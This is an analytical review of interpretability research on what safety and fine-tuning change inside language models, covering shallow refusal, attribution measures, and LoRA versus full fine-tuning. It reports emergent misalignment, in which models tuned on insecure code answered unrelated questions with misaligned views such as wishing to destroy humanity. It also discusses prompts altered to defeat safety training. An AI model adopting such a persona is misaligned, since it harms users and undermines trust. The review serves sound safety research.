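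Steering sometimes damaged the models. In the SFT version of Qwen, the strongest steering cut harmful compliance from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 30%. In the SFT version of Llama, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero at half that strength. A model that can no longer answer simple questions may also stop giving harmful answers, so a fall in compliance is good evidence about refusal only when the model keeps its other abilities, as Gemma did.

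### Explaining the Python refusal

Si and colleagues' tuned Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests and applies it to this model at the last token before the reply. The probe would probably classify the Python question as harmful, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that token track whether the model refuses. The researcher would report that the model had mistaken a programming question for a violent one, and would blame safety training for giving it a crude notion of harm. A probe applied at the end of the question would probably have classified it as harmless, leading the researcher to a different explanation.

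Another researcher compares the tuned model with its base model. On the Python question, the base model's activations might extend some way along the tuned refusal direction, much as Arditi and colleagues found for harmful prompts. This researcher would conclude that pretraining had supplied the refusal and that tuning had only made it more frequent. But a feature inherited from the base model can't explain the differences Nguyen and colleagues found among three tuned versions of Llama. All three started from the same base model, which falsely refused 6% of XSTest's safe prompts, and ended up refusing between 34% and 60% of them.

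The two explanations differ on whether tuning changed how the model represents the question. Cross-model patching could settle this. While the tuned model processes the Python question, the researcher replaces its activations at every question token, in every layer, with those of the base model. The tuned model then processes the remaining tokens as usual. If it still apologises, the base model's representation of the question is enough to trigger the refusal, and tuning must have added the link from that representation to the apology. If it answers, the refusal depended on a change that tuning made to the representation, as the first researcher believed.

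The patch needs two controls. The tuned model should still refuse when given the base model's activations for "How can I kill a person?", and it should answer when given those for "How can I stop a Python process?" If either control fails, the tuned model may be unable to use the base model's activations. Prakash and colleagues patched in the other direction, from tuned models into Llama, and found the activations compatible, but their task was about objects in boxes.

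If the tuned model still apologizes after the patch, the trigger could be either perceived harm or the word "kill". Zhao and colleagues add a question about whether a prompt could cause harm, and the model's answer can help separate the two. If the model replies "No" for the Python question but still refuses it, perceived harm is unlikely to be the trigger. The researcher could then lower the harmfulness reading on the Python question to its level on the "stop" question. If the model still apologized, the word would more likely be the trigger.

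None of these studies ran the test on the Python question, but the existing evidence favours the explanation that tuning added a route from the word to the apology. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of a wrongly refused request, the model usually represents the request as harmless. Kim and Kim increased false refusals of requests containing a particular word by changing which training examples began with an apology.

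## How much of one response comes from fine-tuning

A refusal is often several sentences long, and a link between "kill" and an apology explains only how it begins. Given the apology, the base model might have written the rest in much the same way. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a single response comes from fine-tuning by comparing the base and fine-tuned models' predictions token by token, and by comparing what their layers add to the residual stream.

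### Where the predictions differ

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer from another model, and gave both versions the same text. At each position t in the answer y, they measured the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions:

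KLₜ = Σᵥ P_tuned(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) log [ P_tuned(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / P_base(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

Olmo showed a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on maths, so the pattern is not unique to safety training. It may partly reflect how a tuned model begins any reply.

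Qi and colleagues then tested whether the base models could finish a refusal when given its opening words. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the resulting responses harmful.

| Opening supplied | Base Llama-2-7B | Base Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These figures probably overstate how often the base models refused, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Even so, both models seem to have learned during pretraining that text that starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it.

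This helps explain the Python refusal, because Si and colleagues started from the same base Llama-2-7B. That model could evidently continue an apology without complying, at least when the request was harmful, so safety tuning may have needed to teach it little more than when to apologise.

### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

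Suppose tuning lowers the probability of the first token, h₁, from 0.5 to 0.0005 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, but if the first token appears, the model continues as before.

Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training methods do little to prevent this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes a refusal that begins with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the reward model scores the language model's own responses. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

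To test whether the depth could be changed, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained further on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a refusal sometimes followed as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The retrained model diverged from the base model more at later positions than the original chat model did. When a reply already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model went on to produce harmful content 57% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. The retrained model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The original model was therefore shallow because of how it was trained, and a fairly small amount of unusual data changed that.

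The first few tokens of a response also matter when later tuning weakens refusal. Tuning the chat model on summaries of conversations raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of each response, compliance rose to only 3.2%, with little loss in summary quality. Gemma's chat version kept refusing after ordinary tuning on the same data, so there was no loss of refusal for the penalty to prevent.

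Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, asked which tokens safety training favours, regardless of where they appear in a response. They compared each token's probability in the tuned and base models, averaged the difference over responses to harmful requests, and kept the 50 tokens with the largest increase. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". Adding 5 to the scores of all 50 tokens at every generation step in Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the base version, cut compliance with harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. With 50 random tokens instead, compliance was 35%.

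Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against an unboosted token by e⁵, or about 148. A boost that large could make a model repeat "I cannot" or produce nonsense. Either would also count as harmless, so the result is weaker than it looks. Banning the 50 tokens raised compliance only to 41.5%.

### Suppression later in the response

Preference training can affect later parts of a response than Qi and colleagues' account might suggest. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They compared ordinary DPO with a curriculum that presents the pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's reply before DPO is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

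They measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response:

δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log P_after(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎).

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the curriculum. With natural logarithms, this means training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely under ordinary DPO and about 8,100 times less likely under the curriculum. So even ordinary DPO affected tokens beyond the opening. Its loss includes the probability of the whole rejected response, so lowering the probability of any token in that response can reduce the loss.

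Part of the difference may come from the frozen reference model in DPO's loss. As training makes the safe response relatively more probable, the loss flattens and its gradient shrinks. The curriculum replaces the reference with the current model after each stage, which resets the loss to log 2 and restores the larger gradient. But Kumar and colleagues report suppression figures only for the two complete methods, so the figures don't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the ordering.

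Suppressing unsafe tokens also does not guarantee a refusal, because the probability could shift to any other text. When a reply already began with words from a harmful answer, the three models still produced harmful content in 23% of cases on average after the curriculum, compared with 45% after ordinary DPO.

The training used rank-16 LoRA on only two of the matrices in each attention layer, so a low-rank update can account for much of a response. It is less clear how much of the effect was new, because the starting models were chat models with their safety behaviour removed, not base models, and may have kept features from their earlier safety training. Crediting the suppression to DPO alone would require a comparison with the original base models.

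### Harm remains readable

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a chat model can still represent whether the text is harmful late in a response, despite the similar predictions there. They took harmless and harmful conversations and stopped each reply every 25 tokens, up to 500. At each stop, they inserted the assistant header, the part of the chat template that starts the assistant's turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations there.

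The probes separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations in several families of chat models. Probes on the last generated token did substantially worse, so the choice of token can mislead a researcher here, as it could in Cao and colleagues' models.

Inserting the header also made most of the well-aligned models refuse more than 95% of the time, even when the reply already contained hundreds of tokens of harmful text. Without it, they almost never stopped. Models trained by Qi and colleagues' method did better than ordinary chat models, but their refusal rate fell to about 40% after 500 tokens, well beyond the 100 tokens used in training.

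A shallow effect on the output therefore does not imply a shallow representation. These models could still represent harm deep into a response, but this mostly led to refusal only at the point where a reply normally begins. This fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In a DeepSeek model, the header often failed to restore refusal even though the probe still detected harm almost perfectly, so a model can represent harm without refusing even at the header.

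This conclusion has two limits. First, the header does not normally appear in the middle of a reply, so the probe measures a state that the model would not otherwise have computed. The earlier activations must contain enough information to produce that state, but the model may not have been combining that information as it wrote. Second, the tested models had all been post-trained. A base model might well represent the harm too after 500 tokens of harmful text, in which case the signal would not show what safety training added.

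### Splitting each layer's output

Nuti and colleagues compare the layers themselves instead of the predictions. Their measure, called Tuning Contribution or TuCo, requires both models. It runs the tuned model on a prompt and, at each layer l, also feeds the tuned model's current state xₗ into the corresponding base layer:

PTCₗ = f_base(xₗ, l)

FTCₗ = f_tuned(xₗ, l) − f_base(xₗ, l)

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + PTCₗ + FTCₗ.

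PTC is the pretraining component and FTC the fine-tuning component. They always add up to the tuned layer's real output, so the procedure leaves the response unchanged. It then adds up each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt only, and compares the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖).

The size ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. TuCo is 0 if the fine-tuning components sum to zero and 1 if the pretraining components sum to zero.

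Nuti and colleagues derive the measure from a theorem about how far apart the two models' final states can be. They compute the same ratio for the running totals at every layer and call the largest value β. If the pretrained layers are well behaved in a certain sense, the distance between the final states is at most

L · S · (1 + K)ᴸ · β / (1 − β),

where L is the number of layers, S is the largest output a pretrained layer can produce, and K limits how much that output can change when its input changes. A small β thus limits the effect of tuning, but the limit is very loose. With 32 layers and K = 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ alone is about 4.3 billion.

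TuCo also drops the maximum and uses only the totals at the end, so that the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning add up to 1. But the totals leave out changes that later cancel, which the maximum would have registered. If fine-tuning adds a vector at layer 5 and subtracts it at layer 20, TuCo is 0, even though the layers in between worked on an altered state.

### Scaling the tuned part

To show that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α at every layer, where 1 gives the tuned model and 0 gives the base model. They tried values from 0.75 to 1.25 on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and religion. On questions they had not used to choose α, the values chosen to raise agreement with a given view increased it by 1.6% to 5.2% on average, depending on the model, and the values chosen to lower agreement reduced it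 by 2.8% to 25.2%.

Raising α to 1.25 in the chat version of Llama 2 13B increased its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. That inference risks misattribution, because the experiment changes the strength of the tuned component without examining the data. For example, tuning might have taught the model to sound like a courteous adviser, and pretraining might have taught it to associate such a person with religious belief. Amplifying the tuned component would then increase agreement even if the tuning data never mentioned religion.

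### Chats, web pages and failed refusals

TuCo should be higher on text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on chats from a dataset made for training helpful and harmless assistants with TuCo on 1,000 short excerpts from web pages. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen chat has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt, so 0.5 would be chance. The AUC was at least 0.89 in eight of the nine models and 0.63 in the ninth, a version of Gemma.

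This is a reasonable check, but it doesn't show that TuCo tracks what a text is about. TuCo uses only the last token, and chats tend to end differently from random web page excerpts. Part of the gap could come from how the tuned layers process the end of a user's turn.

The researchers also tested whether TuCo was lower when safety training failed. They combined harmless prompts, harmful requests, and harmful requests altered to defeat safety training, and sampled eight replies to each. A prompt counted as a failure of safety training if at least two replies were not refusals. The table shows how well low TuCo identified the failures.

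| Model | Share of prompts counted as failures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7.4% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.1% | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 85.1% | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.4% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.51 |

In Llama 2 13B, a failure had a lower TuCo than a non-failure 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87). But failures were so rare in that model that a low TuCo would seldom indicate one. With that AUC, a threshold could catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 20% of other prompts. Among 10,000 prompts with 110 failures, it would flag 88 failures and 1,978 other prompts. Nuti and colleagues stress that they intend TuCo for analysis, not detection.

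It is also unclear what the AUC reflects. Altered prompts tended to have a lower TuCo than unaltered ones, and in Llama 2 7B almost all the failures were on altered prompts. The difference in TuCo between failures and non-failures could therefore come partly from the alteration itself, whether or not it worked. Comparing failures with non-failures among altered prompts only would remove that possibility.

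Nuti and colleagues suggest that such prompts work by weakening the fine-tuning component. The scaling experiment could test this. If raising α restored the refusal on a prompt where safety training had failed, without causing refusals on harmless prompts, then a weak fine-tuning component was probably part of the reason for the failure.

### A small share can decide the outcome

TuCo measures the size of the tuned component, but a decision can depend on its direction. Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. The pretraining components sum to (3, 4) and the fine-tuning components to (0.6, −0.8). Their sizes are 7 and 1.4, so

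TuCo = 1.4 / (7 + 1.4) = 1/6.

The ordinary lengths of the two vectors, 5 and 1, give the same answer.

Now suppose that the refusal direction is (0.8, −0.6), and that the model refuses when its final state extends far enough along it. The two contributions are

Pretraining: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0

Fine-tuning: 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.96.

Fine-tuning supplies only a sixth of the total size but all of the contribution to refusal. The reverse can also happen. If the fine-tuning components summed to (6, 8), TuCo would be 2/3, but their contribution to refusal would be 6 × 0.8 + 8 × (−0.6) = 0.

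TuCo alone would therefore be of little use for the Python question. A researcher might find nearly the same value for "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I stop a Python process?", because both are short questions in the same chat format, even if the model refused only the first. The researcher would learn more by projecting both components onto a direction that affects refusal in the tuned model and checking which projection differs between the two questions.

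### Pretrained layers acting on changed states

Even with that projection, the pretraining component could include effects of tuning. It is the output of pretrained weights applied to the tuned model's state, which earlier tuned layers have already changed.

Suppose tuning adds 0.1 along the refusal direction in an early layer. A later layer, which tuning left unchanged, multiplies the state's component along that direction by ten and adds the result to the state. That component is 0 in the base model, so the later layer adds nothing there, but it adds 1.0 in the tuned model. TuCo assigns 0.1 to fine-tuning and 1.0 to pretraining, which makes the tuned share about 9%. But neither amount would be there without tuning, so comparing separate runs of the two models would attribute the full 1.1 to tuning.

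The same problem arises with attention. If tuning changes the activations at "kill" and a pretrained attention head copies them to the last token, TuCo attributes the head's output to pretraining. The problem may also arise with the toxic neurons in GPT-2, whose own weights barely changed under DPO. TuCo would attribute most of the drop in their output to pretraining, although DPO caused it.

Both ways of counting are valid. TuCo identifies which weights produced an output, given the state they received. Comparing separate runs shows what would have been different without tuning. In the example, tuning supplied a signal that the pretrained weights amplified, so an explanation of the refusal has to include both.

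Nuti and colleagues show that the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B prompts containing more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. The difference between the chat and base models' final states shrank at first, presumably because the base model was also picking up the pattern and preparing to refuse. But TuCo rose, because fine-tuning was contributing more within the layers.

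### Narrow behaviour

Measurements on one response also can't show how far the effect of training extends to other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the December update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

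Anthropic reported in May that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well improved behaviour more widely.

This evidence describes the model's behaviour but does not show what training changed inside it. Training might generalise poorly because it added a wrapper that only familiar prompts trigger, because it changed only the first few tokens of a reply, or because it changed the network extensively but taught it a rule that happens to work on the training examples. All three could produce the same test scores, and the last would be compatible with a high TuCo. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the base and tuned models' internals both where the training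 worked and where it did not.

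## LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without any warning about the flaws. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Some of those answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later traced the effect in GPT-4o to a "misaligned persona" feature that the model had before this fine-tuning. Adding the feature's direction made the model more misaligned, and subtracting it made the model less so. If they are right, the insecure code made the model more likely to use an existing persona rather than teaching it to be hostile.

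Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, asked whether this depends on which weights fine-tuning can change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code examples. For one version they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on every linear layer, and for the other they updated all the weights. Both versions used the same prompts, batch size and number of steps. They also trained control models on secure answers to the same coding requests. Every model then answered eight general questions 100 times each, and a separate language model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned.

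Over four training runs from the instruct model (Alibaba's own tuned version), 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Starting from the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. When the instruct model was trained with LoRA on secure code as a control, the rate was 0.1%, so the effect came from the insecure code and not from training on code in general. In a fifth run, the full fine-tuning rate was again near zero. LoRA did not always produce the effect, since one of the five instruct adapters gave almost no misaligned answers.

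LoRA spread misalignment more than full fine-tuning did, but the rates of 3.4% and 0.3% probably overstate the difference, because part of it comes from the format of the answers. In one run, the fully tuned instruct model answered 702 of the 800 general questions with code, which leaves little room for a misaligned opinion, and gave only 87 coherent answers in prose. At half the learning rate, it gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned, compared with about 6% for the rank-32 adapter. At a still lower learning rate, it gave 196 coherent prose answers and 6 misaligned answers. If all 6 were in prose, the misalignment rate was about 3%, the same as for a rank-64 adapter.

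### Movement along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt estimated a persona direction P by subtracting the model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones, in layers 49 to 53 of 64. They then measured how fine-tuning had moved the model's activations on a fixed set of texts:

cos(Δ, P), where Δ = mean activation after tuning − mean activation before tuning.

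A positive value means tuning moved the activations toward the persona. Each row of the table shows one training run that started from the instruct model.

| Weights trained | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Drift, first set of texts | Drift, second set of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
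| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| All weights | 0.1% | 1.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The first set of texts contains the LoRA models' answers that the researchers had used to estimate P. The second contains the untuned instruct model's answers to 20 unrelated questions. On the first set, LoRA moved the model toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the second, every version moved away, and full fine-tuning moved furthest. The order of the two methods is therefore more reliable than the direction of movement, at least for the instruct model. For the base model, the directions were the same on both sets.

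The movement away from the persona also depends little on whether the training code is insecure. Full fine-tuning produced an average drift of −0.065 on secure code and −0.073 on insecure code. With LoRA, the training data mattered on the first set of texts, where the drift was about zero for secure code and +0.11 for insecure code.

Only small parts of the drift and of the LoRA weight update lie along P. The drift's cosine of 0.11 with P means that about 1.2% of its squared length lies along P. Drake and Eberstadt report that the LoRA weight update was 3.7 times as concentrated on P as chance would predict. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so chance is 1/5,120, and the part of the update on P is about 0.07% of its squared size. Only an intervention can show whether such a small component affects the answers.

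### Transplanting the direction

To test whether the direction could cause misalignment, the researchers extracted it from one tuned model and added it to another model that shared only pretraining with the first. In one test, they added the direction from a tuned instruct model to the base model's activations. Across three training runs, this produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. They left out a fourth run because its LoRA model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction.

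Adding P to the untuned instruct model at a comparable strength, however, produced no misaligned answers in 800. The researchers therefore built a second persona direction without using insecure code. They prompted the instruct model to behave either evilly or ethically and took the difference between the mean activations. Adding this direction produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time in the untuned instruct model and 3.9% of the time in the base model, compared with 0.9% for a random direction in the base model.

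The second direction is better evidence that the model could already act out such a persona before it was tuned on the insecure code, because no model tuned on that code was used to find it. But it is weaker evidence that LoRA used the same direction, since the two directions overlap only partly (cosine similarity 0.35 to 0.55) and the LoRA update was hardly more concentrated on the second one than expected by chance.

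### A shortcut that more capacity makes unnecessary

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is a shortcut. Someone who means harm is more likely to write insecure code, so a model that takes on such a persona should predict the training answers better. When they pushed the instruct model's activations toward P, its loss on the insecure code fell, with a slope of −0.52. The slope for a random direction was about zero.

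A low-rank update can change each matrix's output along only a few directions, so strengthening a feature that already helps may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model can learn to write insecure code directly, and strengthening the persona then does little more to reduce the loss. In the fully tuned model, the slope had shrunk to −0.004. Its rate of misaligned answers did not exceed 0.75% at any checkpoint, so the model did not acquire the persona early in training and lose it later.

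A training experiment supports this account. The researchers removed P from the activations while training a rank-32 adapter, then tested the model without removing anything. Across three runs, 0.8% to 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they removed a random direction instead. In the one run where they report it, the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often, so even at rank 32 it could evidently learn the task without the persona.

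*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* similarly reports that LoRA tends to rely on features that were already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning favours simple features.

Some of Drake and Eberstadt's measurements fit the account less well. The slope for secure code was −0.37, so moving toward the persona also made secure code easier to predict, yet LoRA on secure code did not spread misalignment. The researchers treat capacity as a combination of rank and how far training has gone, because changing the learning rate at a fixed rank also changed the share of misaligned answers. A rank-64 adapter gave 5.1% misaligned answers instead of 1.3% at about a third of the usual learning rate, and a rank-1 adapter gave 3.8% instead of 10.4% at three times the usual rate. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA in the same training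 program, so it can't have made the shortcut unnecessary simply by fitting the data better.

### Where the contrast disappears

Full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment when the training data was openly harmful. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers for the instruct model in a single run.

| Training data | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
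| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt propose that harmful advice is already close to the persona, so a model that learns to give it becomes broadly misaligned whichever weights training can change. Their direct measure of this closeness was weak. The loss slopes were more informative because they ranked the harmful datasets in the same order as the rates of misalignment after full fine-tuning, but this comparison covered only four datasets and one model family.

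Removing the persona does not always help either. Pushing activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to 28% on average, while pushing along a random direction lowered it to 12%. The researchers think the rate rose because training compensated by moving the model further toward the persona.

The contrast between the two methods may also be specific to these models. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA on insecure code gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the rate was 1.7%, against 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance. One run on a version of Qwen2.5-32B specialised for code showed the same contrast, with 16 misaligned answers in 400 after LoRA and 1 in 160 after full fine-tuning. Because the rates are low,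 errors by the judge also matter. A person who rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge on 88% of them.

What a model learns through full fine-tuning is generally detectable, too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on three small models and three narrow subjects, including cake baking. Both methods left clear signs of the subject in the activations, and full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones.

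The main consequence for interpretability is that an explanation of an adapter may not apply to a fully tuned model trained on the same data. For example, Kim and Kim used a low-rank update to create their link between a word and an apology. Full fine-tuning on the same responses might have produced the same refusals through a different mechanism, or fewer refusals.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also leaves a recognisable mark on the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum,

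W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

in which each term detects the input direction vᵢ and writes to the output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these vectors before and after tuning. They call a singular vector y of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

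maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, an intruder resembles none of the old vectors.

In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of its matrices at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on maths. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed the scaling constant α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, intruders appeared at every rank.

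Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference to how concentrated the update is. In their account, an intruder appears when the update's strength along one direction exceeds a threshold set by the pretrained matrix. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the update has a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. A rank-1 update puts all 10 into one direction and crosses the threshold. An update of the same size spread evenly over 400 directions has a strength of 10/√400 = 0.5 in each, so it creates no intruder.

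Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many directions. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that capturing 90% of the variance in a full update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. LoRA does not always produce intruder dimensions, though. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruder dimensions ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

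An intruder dimension need not be a new feature, though the name may suggest otherwise. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 perpendicular singular vectors already span every direction. An equal mixture of them has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each one, so it would count as an intruder even though it is made entirely of old directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. A pretrained feature also need not line up with any single singular vector of a weight matrix. An adapter could therefore create an intruder by strengthening an old feature such as the persona, in which case the two findings would be compatible.

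The strongest new direction in a matrix, its top intruder, may also contribute little to the new task. In a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text fell by a third. Reducing pretrained singular vectors of similar strength made that damage worse. An interpreter who starts with the strongest intruder may therefore learn more about why the model lost some of its old abilities than about how it performs the new task. Weakening or removing the intruder and then testing the model's old and new abilities would show which it affects more.

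### Reading a rank-1 adapter

An adapter has one clear advantage for interpretability, which is that everything fine-tuning added to the weights is in a known place. A rank-r adapter reduces each input x to r numbers, Ax, and B turns these into a change in the matrix's output. It is tempting to treat the r numbers as features. But Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix M,

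BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

The two adapters have different internal numbers and exactly the same effect.

Suppose a rank-2 adapter computes two numbers, p, which responds to the word "Wait", and q, which responds to equals signs, and adds pb₁ + qb₂ to the output, where b₁ and b₂ are vectors. Another adapter could compute p + q and p − q instead, and multiply them by (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. Its output would be identical, but each of its numbers would respond to both "Wait" and equals signs. Because the outputs are identical, the model's behaviour can't show which pair of numbers is the right one to interpret.

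Masiak and colleagues remove most of this freedom by keeping only the few largest positive numbers for each token. The simplest solution is to use rank 1, where M is a single number that can change only the scale and sign.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used this property on the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained a rank-1 adapter on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The adapter modifies seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, so it produces 448 numbers per token, 192 in the MLPs and 256 in attention.

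| Test | Before tuning | Rank-1 adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the model, yet it achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Although the 448 numbers in the rank-1 LoRA are easy to read out, most are hard to summarise. Ward and colleagues collected the texts on which each number was largest and had a language model describe them. One number responded to "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another to single-letter variables in maths. But the language model judged only 22% of the numbers to have one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together did better,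 with 62% of its features judged clear.

Evidence that individual adapter components matter is also limited. Disabling components changed the model's predictions, especially in the MLPs of later layers. Steering with the adapter's directions was inconclusive, because it had little effect until Ward and colleagues used more than 50 times the normal strength. The model then tended to backtrack repeatedly, writing "Wait" and similar words.

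A clear label describes what the adapter responds to, but not where that feature came from. The adapter reads activations produced by pretrained layers and possibly altered by adapters in earlier layers. To check the feature's origin, one could run the original model on the same text and apply A to its activations. If the resulting number still responds to "Wait", the feature existed before tuning and the adapter has only given it a new effect. If the response disappears, earlier parts of the adapter must have helped create the feature.

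Ward and colleagues see small adapters as a way to study what fine-tuning does to a model. This works only if the small adapter learns the same thing as full fine-tuning, which similar test scores cannot establish. In Drake and Eberstadt's work with the same Qwen model, the rank-1 adapter gave the most misaligned answers and the fully tuned model gave the fewest. A researcher who had interpreted only the rank-1 adapter would have found the persona and might have wrongly attributed it to the fully tuned model too.

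### Are an adapter's features new?

The shortcut account would be harder to defend if adapters mostly added features that the base model lacked. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) reports evidence that they do. He trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B's attention matrices, using 10,000 ordinary instructions. At six layers, he subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's and trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the differences. He then matched each feature to the most similar direction in a dictionary of the same size that Google had trained on the base model's activations.

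The average best cosine was about 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random directions and concludes that the adapter's features are largely separate from the base model's. But 0 is the expected cosine between two random directions, whereas he took the largest of 16,384 cosines. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of

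1/√3,584 ≈ 0.0167.

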